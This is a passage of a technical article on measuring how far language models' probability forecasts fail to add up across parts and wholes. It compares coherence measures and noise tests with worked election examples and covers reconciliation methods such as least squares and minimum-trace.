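All these tests of elicitation used one subject, standardised stock returns, and one model, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. The model's low starting score makes the multiples look large, but ten times 0.002 is 0.02, still below the score of the election example. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the other 14 models would react the same way, or that the ranking of the 15 would stay the same if the forecasts were requested differently.

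### Decimal places and reasoning effort

Asking for four decimal places helps rule out rounding as the cause of a gap, but the AI may still give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The models could give precise stock forecasts because they had past returns to count. They have no similar record to count for an election, and most of Gemini's answers in the table above are multiples of five. After a test, the tester should check how many different values the AI used, and treat any gap no larger than the usual step between those values as possible rounding.

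Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. The coarser scale is worse for checking whether forecasts add up, because its steps are equivalent to five percentage points, so rounding can account for much larger gaps. Jhang instead asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. This made answers of exactly 0% or 100% less common in every configuration, but in most of them it also made the models respond less to new facts.

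Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through before it answers, should be the same at every level. Otherwise the AI may work through the whole more thoroughly than the parts, and that difference will produce a gap between the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default setting, so their ranking doesn't compare models at equal effort. This may partly explain why an open-weight model from 2025 ranked above much stronger ones.

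More reasoning helps with calculation inside one session. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B an invented protein-classification problem in which the leading candidate's correct probability was 96.7%. The model answered 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. Yet with reasoning switched on, the same model gave a Taiwan blockade 15% in one chat and no blockade 80% in another, for a total of 95%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, likewise report that writing out the reasoning made models' confidence estimates more useful but not coherent. More reasoning in one session doesn't let a model see the answer it gave in another. Running the test at both low and high effort shows how much of a gap comes from mistakes that more reasoning would catch.

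### Search tools

An AI that searches the web adds another possible source of gaps, because it may read different pages for each question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a forecasting agent five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The searches took different paths, and the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points. One run noticed that the site uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and answered 28%, while the average was 57%. (The name did not appear in time.)

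On prediction-market questions, the typical standard deviation between runs was about 10 points for two Gemini models. If each of the four election answers varied that much independently, the gap between parts and whole would have a standard deviation of 20 points, even if the AI's forecasts added up perfectly on average. Making the agent keep a running summary of its evidence and its current probability reduced the spread between runs to about 3 points for both Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. Search may also explain why averaging ten runs reduced Yuan and colleagues' partition errors by 42% but did so little for the stock forecasts, where every session had the same data.

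The evidence the AI sees also depends on the search service and the date. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) sent the same initial queries to four commercial search services and found that four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results. Switching services changed the Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, while four different models reading the same service's results differed by only 0.027. When Tao and colleagues repeated the collection every two days, more than 40% of the addresses were new each time. A tester who asks about the regions on Monday and the country on Wednesday therefore gives the AI different evidence for the two levels.

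Letting the AI search for each question tests the whole system as people use it. To test the forecasting alone, the tester can save the search results and give every run the same ones, as Tao and colleagues did to compare models. For forecasts at several levels, the saved file should combine results from searches on the whole and on every part. Pages about the national race may barely mention the smallest of the three regional parties, so an AI that reads only those pages would have little information for a question about that party.

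## Measuring the gap and allowing for noise

The election forecasts of 20%, 15%, 10% and 35% leave a gap of 0.10. This gap is easy to compute, and its sign shows whether the parts are too high or too low relative to the whole, but it covers only one equation. If a tester divides the same event in several overlapping ways, each division has its own gap, and the tester needs one number for how far all the answers together are from coherence. The tester also needs to know whether the AI would produce the gap again, since its answers vary from session to session.

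### Guaranteed profit and distance

The guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which Andrews and Sarkar use, is the solution to a linear program: an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints contain no products or powers of the unknowns. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event i, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. Write pᵢ for the AI's probability of the event, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The program is then:

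maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here t is the profit in the worst outcome. Without the cap on total stakes, the bettor could increase t without limit by repeatedly doubling every bet.

In the election, the bettor does best by selling a quarter of a ticket on each part and buying a quarter of a ticket on the whole. If the first party wins, the bettor loses 20 cents on that party's quarter ticket, keeps 3.75 and 2.5 cents from the other two, and makes 16.25 cents on the whole, for a profit of 2.5 cents. The other three outcomes give the same profit.

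Every linear program has a dual, which is another linear program with the same best value. The dual of this one is the repair problem described earlier, which is to make the forecasts coherent while keeping the largest change as small as possible. In the election, the repaired forecasts are 17.5%, 12.5% and 7.5% for the three parties and 37.5% for the whole.

No bettor can guarantee a profit of more than 2.5 cents on a total stake of one dollar. Suppose the repaired forecasts were the true probabilities. Each ticket's price would then be wrong by 2.5 cents, so the bets could earn at most 2.5 cents on average, and a profit guaranteed in every outcome can't exceed the average. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that the guaranteed profit from the best bets always equals the size of the best repair, and credits the result to earlier work on measures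 of incoherence from 2002 and 2015.

A different limit on the bets gives a different distance. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately instead of capping the total. If the bettor can trade one full ticket on every event, the guaranteed profit in the election is $0.10, which equals the smallest possible sum of the changes. (Kato also gives the questions weights that sum to one. With equal weights, the result is 0.025 again.)

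The third common measure is the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent set, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the election it is √(4 × 0.025²) = 0.05. When one equation links m answers, and spreading the gap equally among them keeps every probability between 0 and 1, this distance is the gap divided by √m. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, uses it for systems in which several language models each answer part of a question. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the answers summed to 250%, a distance of 0.749 from the nearest coherent set.

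Computing these measures is easy for an ordinary hierarchy, because the possible outcomes are the finest parts plus "none of them". A country with 200 districts has 201 outcomes. With arbitrary yes/no questions, each added question can double the number of outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that checking such a set for coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. A tester can check a few questions at a time, but this can miss errors. If an AI gives 40% to each of three events that can't occur together, any two of them sum to an acceptable 80%, and the tester has to check all three together to see that they total 120%.

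### The logarithmic-market measure

Paleka and colleagues let the bettor trade with a market maker that changes its prices after each trade. The AI's forecasts are the opening prices. A bettor who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Because prices move against the bettor, profits are limited even without a cap on stakes. The measure, V, is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by moving all the prices in a set.

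For a yes/no pair, with forecast a for the event and b for its negation, there is an exact formula:

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b sum to 1, the expression in the outer brackets is also 1 and V is zero. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the expression is √0.20 + √0.30 = 0.995, and V is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as their threshold, so an AI fails if its error is at least as bad as giving two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning.

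For the election, V has to be computed numerically. The trader does best by moving the prices to 17.4%, 13.0%, 8.6% and 39.0%, which gives a V of 0.0084, so the forecasts pass narrowly. When the gaps are small, V is close to the squared gap divided by twice the sum of p(1 − p) over all the answers, which is 0.0083 here.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, derive the same quantity without a market. They look for the coherent forecasts closest to the stated ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a forecaster expects to do, under a logarithmic score, by using one probability when another is correct. They show that for a yes/no pair with a small gap, the quantity is approximately gap²/(4m(1 − m)), where m is the average of a and 1 − b. The denominator shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap gives a larger value there.

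Paleka and colleagues compare two pairs of forecasts, each giving the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. The first pair is 0.5 and 0.6, and the second is 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals miss 1 by 0.1, but V is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to what happened. The first pair implies a 50% and a 40% chance of the event, so if the event happens, the penalty is 0.22 larger for the 40% forecast. The second pair implies an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, so if it doesn't, the penalty is 2.4 larger for the 1% forecast.

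### More questions and rarer events

The measures also respond differently to the number of questions. The table compares the election with two variations on it. The first replaces the three parties with 15 small ones at 3% each, which still sum to 45%, and keeps the whole at 35%. The second combines two unrelated elections, each with the original four forecasts.

| Measure | One election, 3 parts | One election, 15 parts | Two elections, 3 parts each |
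|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 in each |
| Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.071 |
| Logarithmic-market measure | 0.0084 | 0.0077 | 0.0168 |

Adding questions to a set never lowers the guaranteed profit, but dividing the same event more finely can lower it, because the new questions replace the old ones and the bettor has to spread the same dollar over more tickets. Guaranteed profits from two elections don't add up, because the bettor can do no better than put the whole dollar on the election with the less consistent forecasts. Logarithmic-market profits do add up, which makes them convenient for totals over many sets, but a larger test then gives a larger total. Guaranteed profits are therefore comparable only between models that answered the same questions.

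If every answer has an independent random error of the same typical size, the gap grows with the square root of the number of answers, but the straight-line distance stays the same on average. The straight-line distance is therefore the fairest of these measures for comparing divisions into different numbers of parts.

None of the measures in the table handles rare events well. Suppose an AI puts the chance that next year's first nuclear accident happens in each of three regions at 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.3%, but the chance of an accident anywhere in the three at 0.1%. The regional chances sum to ten times the combined chance, but the raw gap is only 0.009, the guaranteed profit about 0.002 and the straight-line distance 0.0045. Even the logarithmic-market measure is 0.0047, less than half the threshold for failing, because the trader's guaranteed profit is limited when all the tickets are nearly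 worthless.

The difference in log-odds works better. Potash takes the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer rebuilt from the parts, so the sign is the reverse of the raw gap's. The result is −0.42 for the election and −2.3 for the nuclear accidents. This measure suits rare events when a tenfold error matters as much at 1% as at 10%, as it does for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so the tester must replace extreme answers with some limit. Potash used 1% and 99%, which suited his items, but those limits would turn the accident forecasts of 0.1% and 1.0% both into 1% and hide the error. The measure also magnifies rounding, since an AI that wavers between 0.1% and 0.2% changes its log-odds by 0.7. Rare events therefore need answers with several decimal places and limits well below the smallest probability of interest.

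### How large a gap noise can produce

Suppose the AI's forecasts add up on average, but each answer varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, their variances add, even for answers that are subtracted. The gap combines four answers, so its variance is 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036 and its standard deviation is 0.06. The election's gap of 0.10 is therefore 1.7 standard deviations from zero. If the errors are also normally distributed, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten, so a tester who checked 200 such sets of forecasts would find about 20 gaps that large.

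Asking each question four times and averaging the answers halves the standard deviation of the gap to 0.03. If the gap is still 0.10, it is 3.3 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.03 is somewhat optimistic for systems that search for evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting agent five times on the same questions and found an average standard deviation of 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. At 0.04, the gap in the election example has a standard deviation of 0.08, and it takes six repeats for a gap of 0.10 to reach three standard deviations. Weaker models can be noisier. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of a forecaster built on a small Qwen model differed by 0.06 on average, even though each forecast was already the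 median of five samples. If the errors are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 per forecast.

The independence assumption can also fail. If something in a run raises all the answers, the errors in the parts add up, while the error in the whole cancels only about one part's worth. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.5 between all the errors, the gap's standard deviation is about twice what the simple calculation gives. A tester can avoid the assumption by asking the full set of questions several times, computing the gap in each run, and taking the standard deviation of those gaps.

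Noise also inflates the average *absolute* gap. If noise gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.06, a forecaster that is coherent on average will have an average absolute gap of 0.048, because positive and negative errors can't cancel once the tester drops their signs. Asking more questions won't reduce this figure, so a tester should compare the measured average with the one that noise alone would produce. Kato cites an audit that did this for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls.

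Kato proves that if every answer is calibrated, the answers averaged over all inputs must be coherent. So an average gap that is clearly different from zero when the signs are kept shows that some answers are miscalibrated. A large average absolute gap doesn't show this. In the 200 elections described earlier, calibrated forecasts were ten points too high in half the years and ten points too low in the other half. Both averages are worth reporting.

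Kotawala proposes a running alarm for systems that keep producing new forecasts. Suppose a model answers each of m questions K times and the system averages the answers. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so if the forecasts are coherent on average, noise makes the average squared distance at most m/(4K). The alarm goes off once enough evidence accumulates that the distances exceed this allowance, and the tester can limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% however long the alarm runs. Because this guarantee holds for any kind of noise, the test is very lenient. With four questions and eight answers to each, the allowance is 0.125, fifty times the election's squared distance of 0.0025. Even if every new set were as bad as the startup forecasts that summed to 250%, the alarm would need at least 16 sets to go off.

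### A coherent forecaster that samples

A tester who has only one answer to each question has to assume how noisy the answers are. Paleka and colleagues base their assumption on an imaginary Monte Carlo forecaster, which has a perfectly coherent model of the world but can get probabilities from it only by simulation. For each question, it runs the model n times and reports the fraction of runs in which the event happens. Its answers would add up exactly if it used the same runs for every question, but it makes new runs for each one, so they add up only approximately.

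The null hypothesis, which the test can reject, is that the AI behaves like this forecaster. The forecaster's answer to a question with true probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, which gives 0.025 at a probability of 50% and 0.005 at 1%. The test divides the absolute gap by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the answers, with 0.001 added to the sum to avoid dividing by zero. It uses the stated forecasts for p because the true probabilities are unknown. The AI fails if the result exceeds 0.129. This threshold is 2.58 standard deviations, so a forecaster that fits the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of failing. The election forecasts give 0.128 and narrowly pass.

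The choice of 400 runs controls how strict the test is, and Paleka and colleagues say it isn't an estimate of any model's noise. A model that is coherent on average but whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.041 would fail the test on the election questions more than one time in five. Because the test can reject a model for noise alone, a tester who wants to know whether the model's judgments conflict has to measure its noise.

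Failure rates also depend heavily on the threshold. One of Paleka and colleagues' checks divides an event into two parts that can't overlap. On real prediction-market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check 79% of the time by the Monte Carlo test and 60% by the logarithmic-market measure, although the two thresholds nearly coincide for a yes/no pair. If many gaps lie close to the threshold, as they may when a model answers in round numbers, a small change in the threshold moves many results from pass to fail. The distribution of the gaps is more informative than the share that fail.

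### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

Repeating the same prompt averages out sampling randomness but not the effect of the prompt's wording. A model might consistently answer too high when a question begins "How likely is it that…" and too low when it begins "Estimate the probability that…". Potash measured this effect in seven models, using invented records about news sources, machine faults and multi-part claims. As in the textile-plant example, he compared each model's direct answer with one calculated from its answers about an unobserved cause. The main comparison covered 90 items, and for some of them he asked the models every question in three wordings.

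Write rᵢₖ for the log-odds gap on comparison i in wording k. Potash treats it as the sum of a true gap μᵢ, which is the same in every wording, and an error that changes with the wording. The calculation has two steps:

rewording noise² = the average, over all comparisons, of the variance of rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and rᵢ₃

persistent incoherence² = the average, over all comparisons, of (mean of rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and rᵢ₃)² − (rewording noise²)/3

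The subtraction is necessary because averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

For example, gaps of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.21. The squared mean is 0.01 and a third of the variance is 0.07, so noise explains all of it. Gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of only 0.01, which leaves a persistent gap of about 0.50. A tester who had used only the first wording would have found the same gap of 0.5 in both cases. (In practice, the formula averages over all the comparisons, because three wordings are too few to judge one.)

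| Model | Mean gap, log-odds | Mean gap, percentage points | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Correlation of gap with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
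| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The mean gap uses one wording and ignores the sign of each gap, so it includes both noise and persistent incoherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest mean gaps, and the difference between them was within sampling error. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

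GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap and almost the same rewording noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence was 0.28 and GLM's only 0.11. Potash concludes that Gemini's judgments really conflict, while GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings would remove much of them. Averaging ten wordings would cut GLM's noise from 0.53 to 0.17, but no amount of averaging would remove Gemini's 0.28. The evidence for this contrast is thin because the estimates rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items and the two intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. The data show persistent incoherence in Gemini, but they don't show that GLM has less.

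The comparison between the same two models also depends on the scale. Their mean gaps are equal in log-odds, but in percentage points GLM's is 4.9 and Gemini's is 3.5. Gemini gave more answers of exactly 0 or 1 than any other model. When Potash moved the limits on extreme answers from 1% and 99% to 0.1% and 99.9%, Gemini's mean log-odds gap rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while GLM's hardly changed.

In most models, the persistent gaps varied in size and direction from item to item. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 above its rebuilt ones, and Gemini's were 0.11 below. But in every model except GLM, the average gap accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence, so subtracting a fixed amount from the model's answers would remove little of it. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items, with a median gap of 0.013, but consistently incoherent on a few.

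The gaps were close to zero when the records about news sources or machine faults stated every probability, so the models only had to calculate. They were largest on claims made of several linked parts with evidence given only in words such as "usually", where the mean gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models had mean gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on machine faults described in words, so vague wording alone doesn't explain the large gaps. Some probabilities for the cause didn't sum to 100%, but this wasn't the main source of the gaps, since rescaling them lowered the mean gaps by at most 0.07.

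Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, at 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while DeepSeek wrote 16,900 and came third. The models differ in more than reasoning length, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The seven correlations between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. Reasoning length varied naturally at a fixed effort setting, though, and Potash didn't test whether changing the setting would change the gaps.

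### Do larger gaps mean larger errors?

Because Potash generated the records from known probabilities, he could also measure how far each answer was from the truth. Within every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

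Part of this relation is mechanical, as Potash points out. If the direct and rebuilt answers differ by 1.0 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.5 or more. The size of this effect depends on how the errors are related. If the two answers had unrelated, normally distributed errors of equal size, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37 from arithmetic alone. Haiku's 0.40 is barely above that. The higher correlations for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.62) and Grok (0.57) may reflect items that are hard in every respect. On the items described in words, the "error" also includes any difference between what the model and the item's author take "usually" to mean.

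Whatever the reason for the correlation, a large gap is a useful warning that an answer is more likely to be wrong. Whether the direct or the rebuilt answer is better depends on the model. When the gap exceeded 0.5, Gemini's rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku, whose direct answers were usually better. Across all comparisons, the rebuilt answer was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

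## Reconciliation methods and what they assume

In Potash's test, neither the direct answer nor the one rebuilt from the parts was reliably closer to the truth. Someone who needs one set of election forecasts still has to choose between 35%, 45% and something in between. Statistical forecasters resolve such conflicts by reconciliation, which adjusts the original forecasts, called "base forecasts", so that they add up.

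### Bottom-up and top-down

Most methods start from the summing matrix, S, which records how the finest parts add up to the totals. It has a row for every forecast and a column for every finest part. For the election it is:

| | First party | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First party | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second party | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third party | 0 | 0 | 1 |

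Multiplying S by three numbers for the parties gives those numbers with their total on top, so the result always adds up. In *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the standard linear methods as ỹ = SPŷ, where ŷ is the list of base forecasts and ỹ is the list of reconciled ones. The matrix P, which is the only part that differs between methods, turns the base forecasts into revised forecasts for the finest parts, and S then adds those up.

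The bottom-up method keeps only the forecasts for the parts and adds them up, which gives 45% for the whole. The top-down method keeps the forecast for the whole and divides it among the parts in fixed shares. In the 200 elections described earlier, the parties supplied 30, 25 and 15 of the 70 prime ministers, so the 35% forecast for the whole would be split into 15%, 12.5% and 7.5%.

Both methods discard information. A textbook section, *The optimal reconciliation approach*, gives the example of tourism, where some regions are busy in summer and others in winter. The national total smooths out these differences, and noise may hide them in the data for a small local area. Top-down even changes forecasts that already add up. Party forecasts of 25%, 5% and 5% with a whole of 35% would also become 15%, 12.5% and 7.5%. Forecasts that were right on average can therefore become wrong on average.

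### Least squares and minimum trace

The least-squares method uses all the base forecasts and finds the coherent set nearest to them, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. This is called projection, and it uses the matrix P = (S′S)⁻¹S′, where S′ is S with its rows and columns exchanged and ⁻¹ marks an inverse. With a single equation, the method divides the gap equally, so the election forecasts again become 17.5%, 12.5%, 7.5% and 37.5%.

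Equal division makes sense if all four forecasts are equally reliable. Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, allows for differences:

P = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

W is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors, where an error is the outcome minus the forecast. Its diagonal holds the variance of each forecast's errors, and each other entry shows how two forecasts' errors vary together. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, so the trace of an error covariance matrix is the total error variance. If the base forecasts are right on average, this P gives the reconciled forecasts the smallest total error variance that any linear method can achieve without introducing bias.

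When there is one equation and the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast absorbs a share of the gap in proportion to its error variance. If each of the three parts has three times the error variance of the whole, the variances are in the ratio 3:3:3:1, so each part absorbs three tenths of the gap and the whole absorbs one tenth. The reconciled forecasts are 17%, 12% and 7% for the parts and 36% for the whole.

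Li and colleagues prove that MinT is equivalent to averaging several forecasts of the same thing. The AI gives two forecasts for the first party. The direct forecast is 20%, and the indirect one, the whole minus the other two parties, is 10% (35 − 15 − 10). If all four answers have the same error variance, the indirect forecast has three times the variance of the direct one because it combines three errors. The best average therefore gives the direct forecast three times the weight, which yields 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%. If the parts have three times the variance of the whole, the direct and indirect variances are in the ratio 3 to 7, so the weights become 0.7 and 0.3 and the average is 17%.

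If the base forecasts for three components each have an error variance of 3, and the forecast for their total has an error variance of 1, the four variances sum to 10. MinT reduces this sum to 7.2, only slightly better than the 7.5 from equal weights. Bottom-up increases it to 18, because it replaces the most reliable forecast with the sum of the three least reliable ones.

### A lower error in every outcome

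Least squares has a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the error variances. The table shows the summed squared error of the four forecasts for each possible election result.

| Next prime minister's party | Base forecasts | Least squares | MinT with variances 3, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0950 | 1.0925 | 1.1178 |
| Second | 1.1950 | 1.1925 | 1.2178 |
| Third | 1.2950 | 1.2925 | 1.3178 |
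| Any other | 0.1950 | 0.1925 | 0.1778 |

Least squares lowers the squared error by 0.0025 in every row. The outcomes always add up, so they lie on the same flat surface as the coherent forecasts. Least squares moves the base forecasts to the nearest point on that surface, along a line at right angles to it. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the outcomes therefore form a right-angled triangle, whose longest side runs from the base forecasts to the outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025.

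The guarantee applies to the total squared error, so individual forecasts can still get worse. If the first party wins, lowering its forecast from 20% to 17.5% raises the squared error on that question from 0.640 to 0.681, but the combined error on the other three questions falls by slightly more.

Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved the general result for projections, including MinT, in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*. The guarantee holds for the measure of distance that the projection minimises. MinT minimises a weighted distance, in which errors on unreliable forecasts count for less, so the weighted error falls in every outcome. The ordinary squared error can rise, and in the table it does whenever one of the three parties wins. Choosing MinT means giving up a guaranteed improvement in ordinary squared error for a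 larger improvement on average.

The idea extends beyond squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any continuous proper score, every incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent set can be improved on in this way. This argument for coherence does not involve bets, so the objections about absent bookmakers do not apply.

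Their theorem also covers nested events. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 95% probability to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent forecasts are 75% for both. Changing the forecasts to these values lowers the summed squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

Hess and Levine state that the improvement must be at least as large as the measured incoherence if the incoherence measure corresponds to the score. Under the logarithmic score, reconciliation shifts the forecasts' log-odds, rather than their probabilities, by equal amounts. In the election example, the log-odds of each party fall by 0.17 and those of the whole rise by 0.17. This gives the same forecasts the logarithmic-market trader reached and lowers the total penalty by 0.0084 whatever the outcome.

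The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the gap, so small gaps yield very small gains. In the election, a total gain of 0.0025 spread over four questions improves the average Brier score by only 0.0006. GPT-5.1's typical miss in the test by Yuan and colleagues was 47 points. If the probabilities in a three-way partition miss 100% by that much, projection is guaranteed to improve the average Brier score by about 0.025.

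### Whether the constraints are exact

The triangle argument holds only if the outcomes always satisfy the equation. If the question set is faulty, such as a partition with a missing case, some outcomes lie off the surface, and projection can then increase the error.

The law of total probability multiplies one forecast by another, so the coherent forecasts form a curved surface. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, show that projection onto a curved surface is guaranteed to reduce the error only under some conditions, such as when the surface bends away from the base forecast. The surface for the law of total probability is saddle-shaped and bends both ways. For such cases, they give a way to estimate the chance that projection will help.

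A tester can avoid the problem by changing the questions. The tester can ask how likely it is that a news source is careful and a plant closes, instead of how likely the plant is to close if the source is careful. Probabilities of joint events can be added directly. They also always have an outcome to score, whereas a conditional forecast has none if its condition is false.

### Whether the forecasts are right on average

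The claim that MinT is the best method assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased. Language models' forecasts may well be biased, since a lean towards 50% raises every small probability.

Suppose the correct probabilities are 20%, 15% and 10% for the parties and 45% for the whole, and the AI moves each a fifth of the way to 50%. It then answers 26%, 22%, 18% and 46%. The parts sum to 66%, 20 points more than the whole, so least squares moves every forecast by five points, to 21%, 17%, 13% and 51%. The three parts are now much closer to correct, but the whole goes from one point too high to six points too high. The total squared distance from the correct probabilities still falls, from 0.015 to 0.005, as least squares guarantees even for biased forecasts. That guarantee doesn't extend to each individual forecast, including the one for the whole, which may matter most.

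The remedy is to remove the bias before reconciling. If past questions show that the AI shifts its forecasts a fifth of the way from the correct probability toward 50%, reversing that shift recovers the correct probabilities in this example and leaves no gap to reconcile.

Forecasts near 0 or 1 are particularly prone to bias, because errors have more room in one direction than in the other. Some estimators avoid this bias. The share of successes in a random sample, for example, is an unbiased estimate of a probability, so *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) overstates the problem in saying that no unbiased estimator exists for a quantity that cannot be negative. But an AI that never answers below 1% will, on average, overestimate the probability of very rare events.

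### Where the weights come from

A company that has forecast monthly sales for ten years can estimate W from 120 errors per region, but an AI that answers a question about one election has no past errors to use. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* (Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that W is hard to obtain even for ordinary time series when forecasting more than one step ahead, and that forecasters use approximations.

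When an AI is asked the same question many times, the variance of its answers doesn't measure how far they are from what happens. In the stock-return experiment, nearly all the answers stayed the same when repeated. A reconciliation method that based its weights on this variance would treat any answer that never changed as perfect and adjust only the others.

Weights based on repeats can change the wrong forecasts, as the 200 elections show, where the AI ignored the polls only when asked about the three parties together. If its answers about the individual parties varied a little between sessions, these weights would keep the combined forecast at 35% and change the parties' forecasts to fit. Weights based on outcomes would keep the parties' forecasts and change the combined one, because the parties' forecasts were right and the combined forecast was wrong by exactly the difference between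 it and their sum.

Outcomes are noisy, however. Even a perfect forecast of 35% misses by 0.65 or 0.35, because the event either happens or doesn't. A tester who estimates only the variances in W mostly measures this noise, and the forecasts closest to 50% look the least reliable even if every forecast is perfect. Using the full matrix avoids this problem. Outcomes always add up, so their noise can't contribute to the gap and cancels out of the formula.

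When the forecasts must satisfy only one equation, the calculation is a simple regression. The tester collects past sets of forecasts with known outcomes and, for each question, finds the slope of the errors against the gaps. That slope is the share of a new gap to correct in that question's forecast. In the 200 elections, the slope is 1 for the whole and 0 for each party, so the regression gives the bottom-up answer from the data.

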